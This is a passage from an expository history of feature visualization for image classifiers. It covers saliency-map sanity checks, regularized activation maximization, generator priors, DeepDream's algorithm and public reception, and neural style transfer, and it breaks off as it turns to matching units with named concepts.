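Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* why a picture can look convincing without describing a unit. They showed that, in a small untrained convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class score it starts from.

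The reason lies in which filters survive the ReLU. Take a patch y and filters w whose weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. Guided backpropagation keeps a filter only if it responded to the patch, that is, if w · y > 0. Averaged over all filters, with the dropped ones counted as zero, what remains is

E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖.

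This average points in the direction of the patch. For the two-pixel patch (0.6, 0.8) and c = 1, it is about (0.24, 0.32), the same patch at lower contrast. The random filters point in every direction, but the ones that respond all have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to it cancel on average. Guided backpropagation also gives each of these filters a positive weight, so their components along the patch add up.

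The gradient includes only filters that responded, but gives them both positive and negative weights, so the sum is noise. A deconvnet without pooling uses positive weights but includes filters that did not respond, so its sum is also noise. With max pooling, the switches mostly select positions where a filter responded. This excludes the filters that did not respond, and the deconvnet behaves much like guided backpropagation.

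Nie and colleagues confirmed each step with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat. Once they added max pooling, the deconvnet did too. In a randomly weighted VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet classifier, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail, while the gradient still produced noise. Small filters also matter, because recovering a small patch takes far fewer filters. In a network where every hidden unit took the whole image as input, 70,000 units produced a worse picture than 64 filters in the convolutional network.

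Training does affect the pictures. Trained filters don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the pictures reproduce only part of the photograph, which Nie and colleagues called partial image recovery. The part reproduced hardly depends on the class. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and found that the distance between the two maps was far larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly changed the other two.

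Nie and colleagues' gradient results conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's, whose gradient maps also barely changed with the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured distances between maps over many photographs. But two noisy maps can be far apart without either marking the right object. Nie and colleagues also tested only class scores, while Zeiler and Fergus had mostly projected from channels in the convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's test is more relevant to those channels, and for them too, changing the unit made less difference the deeper the layer.

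### Randomizing a trained network

One can also start with a trained network and randomize its weights. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that several methods gave similar maps for trained and randomly weighted networks. The same team's fuller study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), developed this comparison into two tests.

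In the first test, they replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the output and working down. For Inception v3, a successor of Inception V1, this took 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using measures such as the correlation between the two rankings of pixels. In the second test, they trained small networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95% of the training images, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

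The gradient passed, since its maps changed when the weights or labels did, but guided backpropagation failed. On an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, its map for a trained network was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with completely random weights. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) later described guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector. The team did not test the deconvnet, though Nie and colleagues' results with a random VGG-16 suggest it would have failed too.

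*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also traces edges in such maps to the convolutional design. In a network with a single 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU, whose output is the sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. This pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

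The main reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the outcome depends on the data. Its tests used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. The maps for a trained network concentrated on the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from the maps for a random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed, so these tests gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

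These findings are compatible with Nie and colleagues' account. A network trained only to name digits may learn filters that ignore shapes, and guided backpropagation would then leave the shapes out. The method could therefore show what a network has learned to ignore entirely without showing what distinguishes one class or unit from another.

Randomization remains a common check. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticizes it, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses it and reports that its own maps change greatly when the weights are randomized.

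### Evidence from occlusion and retraining

Several of Zeiler and Fergus's conclusions don't depend on the deconvnet, so these criticisms don't affect them. The grey-square experiment, for example, used only forward passes, so it is still good evidence that the classifier relied on the dog's face and did not recognize the scene from its background alone.

In a second occlusion experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs, recorded which layer-5 activations rose and which fell, and measured how often these changes differed between photographs. The disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed covers. With only five photographs, this is modest evidence that the network represented the same part somewhat similarly in different dogs, although nothing in its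 design required this.

The redesigned network's lower error also does not depend on how the images are interpreted, and neither do the results of retraining AlexNet without some of its layers. Removing two middle convolutional layers raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 22.1%, removing the two large layers before the output raised it to 22.4%, and removing all four raised it to 50.1%. Zeiler and Fergus concluded from this that depth mattered more than any particular layer.

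A separate experiment also supports the progression from simple to complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on the activations of single layers to recognize the objects in Caltech-256, another set of labelled photographs. Accuracy was 24.6% with layer 1, 46.0% with layer 3, 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7. Later layers therefore contain more information about object categories that a linear classifier can use, but these results don't show what any one channel responds to.

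The interpretation of the grass channel is less certain. It relies on the projections, and the three published occlusion examples do not include this channel. Its nine photographs did activate it strongly, and grass may well be the reason. One could test this by covering only the grass in each photograph, then only the objects, and comparing how far the activation falls.

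## 2014 to 2016: Making the images look natural

Deconvnet pictures look natural because each one comes from a photograph. Activation maximization starts from noise, so researchers who want natural-looking images have to build that preference into the optimization. From 2014 several groups did so, and most of their methods fit one general form:

x* = arg max a(x) − λR(x).

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(x) is a penalty that is large for images unlike photographs, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues' L2 penalty is one example of R(x).

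An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on λ. Suppose the optimizer compares two images for the same unit, and the penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.

| Image (invented numbers) | Activation | Total variation | Result at λ = 0.01 | Result at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 40 | 900 | 31 | −5 |
| Smooth | 25 | 100 | 24 | 20 |

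The objective favors the noisy image at the lower weight and the smooth one at the higher weight. The switch happens at λ = 15/800, or about 0.019. The network doesn't determine whether λ should be above or below this value, so the researcher has to decide. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) therefore treats the regularization as itself an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture.

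### Total variation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, introduced total variation to this field. For a grey image with pixel values x(i, j), their penalty is

R(x) = Σ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2),

and for a colour image they add up the three channels. Standard total variation has β = 1. Three images with a single row of four pixels show how it differs from the L2 penalty.

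| Row of pixels | Sum of squares (L2) | Total variation, β = 1 | Same penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ramp: 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.33 |

Unlike the L2 penalty, total variation distinguishes the edge from the noise. With β = 1, however, it penalizes an abrupt jump no more than a gradual ramp. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this left isolated spikes in their images at the points where strides and pooling sample the picture, because a tiny spike with a short boundary reaches a required value at one point with the smallest penalty. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, because it penalizes sharp changes more than gradual ones. In a longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), they acknowledged that at β = 2 the penalty is a quadratic norm, not total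 variation.

They also penalized the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, which keeps values within a normal range. Total variation is still in use. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) tested it on networks trained on brain scans, and *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) gives it as an example of a regularizer for activation maximization.

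### Reconstructing a photograph from one layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi first used these penalties for representation inversion, which asks how much of a photograph one can recover from a single layer's activations. They ran a photograph through the network, recorded the activations Φ₀ of one layer, and discarded the photograph. Starting from noise, they then looked for an image x that minimized

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

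where Φ(x) is the layer's activations for x. Unlike the deconvnet, this method uses no pooling switches, so all information about the photograph comes from the chosen layer.

They inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 ImageNet photographs. They measured the reconstruction error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original photograph, expressed as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

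| Layer | Error at λ = 0.5 | Error at λ = 5 | Error at λ = 50 | Weight they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| First fully connected layer | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

The first few layers kept almost everything in the photograph. Images reconstructed from any of the convolutional layers were recognizable copies, though fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, gave images with similar parts in different arrangements. For instance, when a photograph of a flamingo was reconstructed from the last two layers, the result showed several flamingos or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Since such an image produces nearly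 the same activations as the photograph, these layers have discarded much of the information about where the bird was and how many there were.

The class scores have the lowest error but give some of the least faithful pictures, because the error is measured on activations, not pixels. For the deeper layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred a weight that increased the error but made the pictures easier to interpret, arguing that the method should give visually meaningful images. When they lowered the weight considerably, the activations still matched very well but the images barely resembled photographs.

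A smoothness penalty contains no information about what a flamingo looks like, so the recognizable parts of a reconstructed flamingo must come from the activations. It is harder to tell why detail is missing. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deepest layers capture only a sketch of the object, but they used a penalty 100 times stronger for those layers than for the first ones, and that would have removed some detail by itself.

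They also inverted the two halves of AlexNet's channels separately. One half produced blurred colours, and the other produced fine detail in brightness. This is consistent with the split between colour-specific and colour-insensitive filters that Krizhevsky and colleagues had seen in the first layer.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to turn activations back into photographs, so the prior came from training data instead of a formula. Once trained, the network took about 5 milliseconds per image. Similar networks later served as image generators for activation maximization.

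### The Deep Visualization toolbox

Jason Yosinski and colleagues released two tools with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. One displays the activations of a chosen layer while the network processes an image or a video, so a user can change the input and watch which channels respond. The other computes images by activation maximization with four regularizers, which modify the image during the ascent:

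- L2 decay multiplies all pixel values by a number slightly below 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which suppresses fine patterns.
- One clipping rule sets pixels with small values to zero.
- A second clipping rule sets pixels to zero if they have little effect on the activation.

Modifying the image is similar to subtracting a penalty. One step against the gradient of (λ/2)‖x‖² subtracts λx from the image, leaving (1 − λ)x, which is exactly L2 decay. Blurring shrinks fine patterns more than coarse ones, and *Feature Visualization* points out that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose weight depends on spatial frequency.

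Blur and total variation also weaken the edges of real objects, because those edges are high-frequency patterns too. Blurring at every step gave recognizable but overly soft images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune later got better results by reducing the blur during the run and combining it with jitter, a random shift of the image at each step. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the toolbox's results also depend heavily on the starting image.

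### Starting from clusters of photographs

Multifaceted feature visualization exploits this dependence. The "grocery store" unit in an ImageNet classifier has to respond to rows of fruit as well as to shop fronts, and a single ascent from noise tends to mix them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave each type of image its own starting point:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
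2. Reduce each list of activations to two coordinates, so that similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the photographs into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximization from each average, with total variation and jitter as priors.

For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and for "movie theater", the seats inside and the façade by day and by night. For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 validation photographs that activated each unit most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets, but the facets grew more varied from the third layer upward.

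The images had more natural colours and fewer repeated fragments than earlier ones. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took this as evidence that classifiers learn the overall structure and context of objects, contrary to what the fooling images had suggested. But the starting image supplies some of that context. For example, one starting image, the average of 15 "milk can" photographs, contained a blurry brown surface, which the ascent turned into a table under the can. When the ascent didn't start from the average, it produced a can with no setting, so the table is weak evidence about the milk-can unit.

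The starting image only partly determines the result. The "ostrich" unit also responded to a cluster of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, but ascent from the average of those photographs still produced ostriches. One unit in the first fully connected layer produced something like a turtle with goggles even when the ascent started from human faces or cars. The photographs that activated it most strongly included turtles, scuba divers and sharks, but also bells and trucks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune could not determine whether it represented an underwater theme, a round outline or a mixture of unrelated things. They also set the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that a unit has ten facets. *Feature Visualization* later described the method's success as limited.

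### Searching the inputs of an image generator

Penalties written by hand capture only simple properties of photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) instead used a generator, a network trained to produce images, which turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. Its output had to match the photograph's pixels, produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and fool a second network that was learning to distinguish generated images from real ones.

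To visualize a unit, Nguyen and colleagues held both networks fixed and changed only the code y:

y* = arg max a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

At each step the gradient passes from the unit back to the image, then through the generator to the code. The search changes only the code, so it can reach only images that the generator can produce. Limiting each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs improved the images substantially.

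Nguyen and colleagues produced far more realistic images than earlier ones, including whole table lamps and birds on branches. But the realism depended on the generator. For the same unit, generators trained to invert convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while those trained to invert fully connected layers produced coherent objects. The researchers chose the generator and other settings by image quality. They could not have used activation to choose, because they reported no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was.

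### Testing whether the generator supplied the content

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pictures reflected the units' preferred inputs or the bias of the prior. They trained three networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. To alter the images, they cut them into quarters and shuffled the pieces for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They then visualized the class units with the same generator, which had learned only from ordinary photographs.

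Units for ordinary classes produced ordinary-looking pictures, while units for altered classes produced pictures with cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details. The generator therefore does not force every picture to look like a normal photograph, and some of the structure must come from the network under study.

This doesn't establish that an ordinary network has learned the coherent structure in its pictures. The specially trained networks had to distinguish normal images from altered ones, so they had to learn something about arrangement, colour or sharpness, though for the shuffled images the seams between quarters might have been enough. Ordinary ImageNet training doesn't require networks to make that distinction. If a unit responds to just a beak and some orange feathers, the generator may still complete the bird. Testing this would require running the generator on units known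 to be insensitive to overall structure and checking whether it still produces whole objects.

A second test split five classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", into standard views and all other photographs. Only 2% of the school buses and 3% of the tabby cats in the original training data appeared in a standard view, and the images first generated for these classes showed textures or off-centre parts. After retraining on the split classes, the generated images for the standard-view units showed whole buses and whole cats. The images changed with the training data while the prior stayed the same, which is good evidence that they reflect what the units learned.

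The generator also worked on networks trained on other data. It produced convincing scenes for an AlexNet trained on MIT Places, a collection of 2.5 million photographs of scenes in 205 categories. Pictures for a network that classified human actions in video were less sharp. Images were also worse for Inception V1, and worse still for the 50-layer classifier ResNet, although both had been trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the generator suits networks built like CaffeNet, or that gradients deteriorate in deeper networks. Faces of humans and animals came out poorly even for hidden units in CaffeNet, so a poor picture may reflect the generator's limits rather than what activates the unit.

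All these comparisons relied on people looking at pictures. Such comparisons are convincing for large differences, such as a bird cut into quarters, but not for judging whether a particular background or texture matters to a unit.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The generator method had another weakness. From different starting codes, it tended to produce nearly the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it always drew a close-up of the flower against green. This matched the photographs with the highest activation but not the variety of the class. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating visualization as drawing samples from a probability distribution. The probability of an image x given a class c is proportional to

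p(x) · p(c | x),

where p(x) is how likely the image is in general and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for the class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and gradient steps on that sum give the update rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + noise(ε₃).

The ε₁ term moves the image toward more likely images of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it toward the target class. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation ε₃, so that the process keeps producing different images instead of settling on one.

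The penalty in the general form can also be seen as defining a probability distribution over images, where log p(x) equals −λR(x) plus a constant. Choosing a penalty then means choosing which images to treat as likely. Using no penalty treats every grid of pixels as equally likely, and L2 decay corresponds to a normal distribution centred on the average image.

| Method | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
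| No prior, as for fooling images | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 decay | λ | 1 | 0 |
| Best Plug and Play version | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The framework may also explain why raw class scores had worked better than softmax probabilities. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor, so the gradient nearly vanishes when the class starts out unlikely. The gradient of the log probability lacks this factor, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked well. This suggests that the earlier trouble may have come from tiny gradients rather than from the influence of other classes.

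To estimate the ε₁ term, they used a denoising autoencoder. If D(x) is its cleaned-up version of x and σ is the standard deviation of the training noise, then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ².

The network's correction therefore points toward more likely images. The version that corrected pixels directly modelled photographs poorly and moved slowly from one kind of image to another. The best version corrected the generator's input code instead. It turned the code into an image, passed the image through AlexNet to get a new code, and used the difference between the two codes as the correction.

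The resulting pictures were more varied. Those for a hidden unit in AlexNet that earlier work had identified as a face detector included human faces, dog faces and things that only vaguely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. A large ε₁, the weight of the prior, still pulled the pictures toward generic images and away from the target class.

When paired with a different network, the generator could draw some, but not all, subjects outside its training categories. With the MIT Places classifier, it drew alleys and hotel rooms, which were not among those categories. With a captioning network, it drew red or blue cars on request but failed to produce good images of "people" or "giraffe", which were also missing from the training categories. Some of its images were unrecognizable yet scored highly for the requested caption, so even a learned prior did not fully prevent fooling images.

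## 2015: DeepDream

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post published on 18 June 2015, brought feature visualization to a wide public. It appeared after the first smoothness penalties and before the first generator priors. The post showed two procedures. One computes an image for a chosen class. The other, soon known as DeepDream, takes a photograph and strengthens whatever a layer already responds to in it.

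### Class images and the dumbbells

The first procedure is activation maximization with an image prior. Mordvintsev and colleagues generated an image of a banana by starting from random noise and gradually changing it to raise the network's score for the banana class. This worked poorly until they also required the image to share some statistics of photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. They were surprised that networks trained only to distinguish classes contained so much of the information needed to generate images of them.

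Their best-known finding came from this procedure. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that perhaps no training photograph had shown a dumbbell without an arm.

Gradient ascent would add an arm, like the lawn behind a dog, only if doing so raised the score. A preference for correlated pixels contains no information about arms, so arm-like patterns very probably count as evidence for "dumbbell" in this network.

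The ascent could add arms to the dumbbell images even if they raised the score only a little, so the images don't show that a high score requires an arm. A dumbbell lying on a gym floor might still score highly. Erasing the arms from photographs of dumbbells and recording how far the score falls would measure their importance. The post reports neither this test nor a count of training photographs with arms, so its explanation remains a guess.

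Relying on arms is also not a mistake under the training task, because each ImageNet photograph has one label and any cue that predicts the label reduces the error. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that the yearly ImageNet competition added a localization task in 2011 to test whether algorithms learn the object itself rather than its context.

### The DeepDream algorithm

For the second procedure, one chooses a photograph and a layer, but no class. The post sums up the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The code that Google released two weeks later, in a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* after the software library it uses, turns this into an objective:

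L(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²,

where x is the image and the sum covers the activations aᵢ of every channel at every position in the layer. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm of the activations. Its gradient points in the same direction, and the code rescales the gradient anyway, so the steps are identical.

Squaring the activations creates a feedback loop. The gradient is

∂L/∂x = Σ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x,

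so each activation counts in proportion to its current size. Suppose a patch of cloud produces an activation of 4 in a channel that responds to birds and 1 in a channel that responds to cars. The bird channel then has four times the weight of the car channel, and a channel at 0 has none. A step makes the cloud slightly more birdlike, which raises the bird channel's activation and therefore its weight in the next step. If the objective were a plain sum of activations, the bird and car channels would have equal weight.

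With the notebook's default settings, the full procedure runs as follows:

1. Make three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, and begin with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random amount of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, wrapping the edges around.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer and compute the gradient g of L with respect to the pixels.
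4. Add 1.5 · g / mean(|g|) to the image, undo the shift, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has had ten updates.
6. Subtract the copy of the photograph from the result, which leaves only the added detail. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger copy, and return to step 2. Stop after the full-size image.

Dividing by the mean magnitude of the gradient makes each step change the pixel values by 1.5 on average, however steep the objective is. Ten steps at one image size can therefore change them by no more than 15 out of 255 on average. Small changes can alter what people recognize. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, shows a photograph of meatballs that DeepDream turned into dog heads, and notes that the two versions look very similar from a distance.

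The random shift, or jitter, counteracts the grid-like patterns that strides and pooling leave in the gradient. These patterns stay fixed relative to the network's input grid, so when the image moves, they fall on different pixels and tend to average out over many steps. The default layer is the output of module 4c in Inception V1, where neighbouring positions lie 16 pixels apart in the input, so shifts of up to 32 pixels cover every alignment.

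DeepDream produces both large and small shapes because it works on the image at several sizes. A unit in module 4c has a receptive field at most 299 pixels wide, by the same calculation as in the table for Inception V1. The notebook's example, a photograph of the sky, is 1024 pixels wide, and its smallest copy is 373 pixels wide. One unit can respond to most of the width of the smallest copy but to less than a third of the width of the full-size image. An eye drawn 50 pixels wide in the smallest copy is about 137 pixels wide at full size, and the later rounds add smaller eyes in and around it.

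Google's notebook also makes an endless zoom by repeatedly feeding the output back in, enlarging the image by about 5% after each run. After 100 frames, the picture covers an area that was about 6 pixels wide in the original photograph, so the photograph no longer matters. Some patterns appear more often than others. The notebook compares them to basins of attraction, which are regions from which an optimization always reaches the same end point.

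The zoom can also start from noise. The resulting image then depends on the jitter and the series of sizes as well as the network, though Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed that it is purely the product of the network. *Feature Visualization* lists both techniques among the field's methods of regularization. Jitter favours patterns that survive a small shift, and the series of sizes favours patterns that can appear at several scales.

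### Strokes, animals and dogs

Amplifying lower layers produces strokes and simple ornaments, while amplifying higher layers produces complex features or whole objects. As Zeiler and Fergus had found, channels in lower layers respond to edges and textures, so these are all the algorithm can amplify there. Amplifying one set of filters in module 3b, whose receptive field is 59 pixels, makes the notebook's sky look like an impressionist painting.

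A variant in the notebook uses a second picture as a guide. For each position in the image, it finds the position in the guide with the best-matching activations and increases the dot product of the two sets of activations. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) used a picture of a fire truck as the guide. Matching activations at a lower layer added rectangles, curves and a reddish tinge to the output, while using a higher layer added many truck-like parts.

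The starting photograph also affects the result. In the post's examples, towers and pagodas filled horizon lines, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. *Informing Artificial Intelligence Generative Techniques using Cognitive Theories of Human Creativity* (2018) observes that features grow first in regions that already contain them. But after many iterations, every region turns into some strongly activating feature.

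Dogs are so common in DeepDream images because of the training classes. Of the 1000 ImageNet classes, 120 are dog breeds, 90 of which the organizers added in 2012 to test fine distinctions. Each class has at most 1,300 training photographs, so dogs make up no more than about 12% of the training set, which hardly seems enough to explain how often they appear. Mordvintsev gave the art blogger Jason Bailey a further reason, which is that the network devotes much of its capacity to telling breeds apart (Bailey (2019), *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*). If many channels respond to snouts, ears and fur, an objective that sums over all channels will favour dogs, but Mordvintsev did not say how many such channels there are.

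DeepDream's output changes with the training data, which is stronger evidence that the dogs in its images come from ImageNet rather than the algorithm. The same algorithm produced arches and windows with networks trained on MIT Places scenes, and car parts with a network trained on photographs of cars.

### From a leaked image to an auction

Alexander Mordvintsev worked in Zurich on Google's filter for search results, and visualization was a side project. In *DeepDream*, adapted from his book on art and machines, Miller dates the discovery to the early hours of 18 May 2015, but the earliest picture Bailey published is dated 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that he had been trying to make a network add detail to a real image, and that it added details he hadn't expected. He posted some results on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly.

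One picture leaked in June, before the post appeared. It showed a creature made of squirrels, slugs, dogs and many eyes, and it circulated on Reddit with a caption claiming that a computer had made it "on its own". Vice reported that some users suspected a hoax by a human artist. An unnamed inside source told the magazine that an engineer had written the program as a joke, to replace human features with animal ones, but the published algorithm has no such function.

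On 1 July 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* and asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream. Users needed some skill to run it because they had to install Caffe, but websites soon let anyone upload a photograph. Popular Science's *Now You Can Turn Your Photos Into Computerized Nightmares With 'Deep Dream'* directed readers to two of them. People had made hundreds of thousands of images by 19 July, according to *Scary Brains and the Garden of Earthly Deep Dreams* (Neurocritic, 2015).

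Several artists tried to avoid the dogs typical of DeepDream images. In *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) switched between layers and found less common shapes, such as chalice-like bowls. Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he had trained a network on album covers with a "skull" category, and that the network tended to turn any face into a skull. He also switched off selected activations, which he called "neural lobotomy". Researchers would call this ablation, but he used it to produce textures rather than to measure what the network lost.

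On 26 February 2016 the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco exhibited and auctioned 29 works made with neural networks, as Tyka (2016) had announced in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*. A print by Memo Akten, based on a satellite view of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sold for the highest price, $8,000. Akten (2015) reports total sales of $97,600 in *All watched over by machines of loving grace*, but *Google’s Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, an article by Cade Metz on the foundation's site, gives a total of roughly $84,000.

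### Machines that dream

Journalists mostly described the pictures as dreams. The Guardian wrote that androids "dream of mesmerising, multicoloured landscapes", and Gizmodo described "dreams created entirely by artificial neural networks". Metz wrote that the technique was showing people the dreams of a machine, and Miller asked whether Mordvintsev had found a way into the machine's unconscious. Google had encouraged this description. In its post, it called the images generated from noise "dreams", in quotation marks, and in the notebook it invited readers to let the network "reveal its dreams". One reader asked "Should I be scared?" in the comments under the post, of which KQED counted 2,324.

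An image classifier returns numbers only when someone gives it an input. In DeepDream, a separate program changes the picture, and people choose the photograph, the layer, the objective and the number of steps. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The word "dream" is therefore misleading, because it suggests activity that goes on by itself. The Reddit caption was also wrong to say the computer worked on its own, although nobody drew the eyes and snouts by hand.

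A DeepDream image shows which patterns a layer can respond to, not how the network would classify the original photograph. In a photograph of a cloud, a dog-related channel may have only a weak activation, which later layers outweigh when the network classifies the picture. DeepDream raises that activation dozens of times in succession. Viewers also wrongly concluded from the finished images that such networks detect dogs everywhere.

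In an article on DeepDream, the art organization Rhizome attributed part of the images' appeal to the promise of seeing algorithms, which the press often treated as a kind of sorcery. The eyes made it look as though hidden forces were watching. Rhizome also traced the dog faces to the dog breeds in ImageNet, an explanation already circulating on Reddit in July 2015. The images did reveal something about the network, but viewers needed to know about the training data to recognize it.

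### Neural style transfer

In August 2015 another method began to produce pictures by optimizing an image against a trained network. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, combined the content of one picture with the style of another. Whereas DeepDream makes activations as large as possible, style transfer tries to match values taken from the two source pictures. It looks for the image x that minimizes

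α · (content difference) + β · (style difference),

where α and β set the relative importance of the two terms. The content difference compares the activations of x in a later layer with those of the content picture, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done to reconstruct photographs. The style difference compares how strongly channels activate together, in several layers. For channels i and j, one multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products:

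G(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), summed over positions p.

If a channel for swirls and a channel for yellow both have an activation of 2 at one position and 0 everywhere else, G is 4, wherever that position is. If they reach 2 at different positions, G is 0. The measure records that the swirls are yellow but not where they are. It captures colours, textures and brush strokes, but little of what an art historian means by style.

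Evans takes the results as evidence that features learned from photographs are general enough to describe the low-level structure of paintings. But much of what appears in the output image comes from the content and style pictures, so it provides less evidence about any particular unit than an image generated from noise does.

### Code and techniques for later research

DeepDream was of limited use for studying individual units because its objective covers a whole layer. A picture full of snouts, for example, does not show which channels respond to them. Later work did reuse its techniques. *Feature Visualization* credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing jitter and multi-scale optimization, and lists three projects from 2015 and 2016 that reused jitter.

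Google archived the *deepdream* repository in December 2023, but its machine-learning library, TensorFlow, still has a tutorial on a minimal version of the algorithm. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) introduced Lucid, a visualization library built on the DeepDream work. Olah and Mordvintsev had already returned to the original research question in *Feature Visualization*, applying the same techniques to individual channels.

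## 2014 to 2017: Matching units to named concepts

The snouts and ears in DeepDream's images suggested that networks trained on ImageNet have many channels that respond to dogs, but the images didn't show how many. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already counted such units in a close copy of AlexNet by asking people to name each unit. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as legs.

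### Object detectors in a scene classifier

Zhou and colleagues were more interested in a second network of the same design, trained on photographs from the MIT Places dataset. Each photograph had a single scene label, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and no label named an object.

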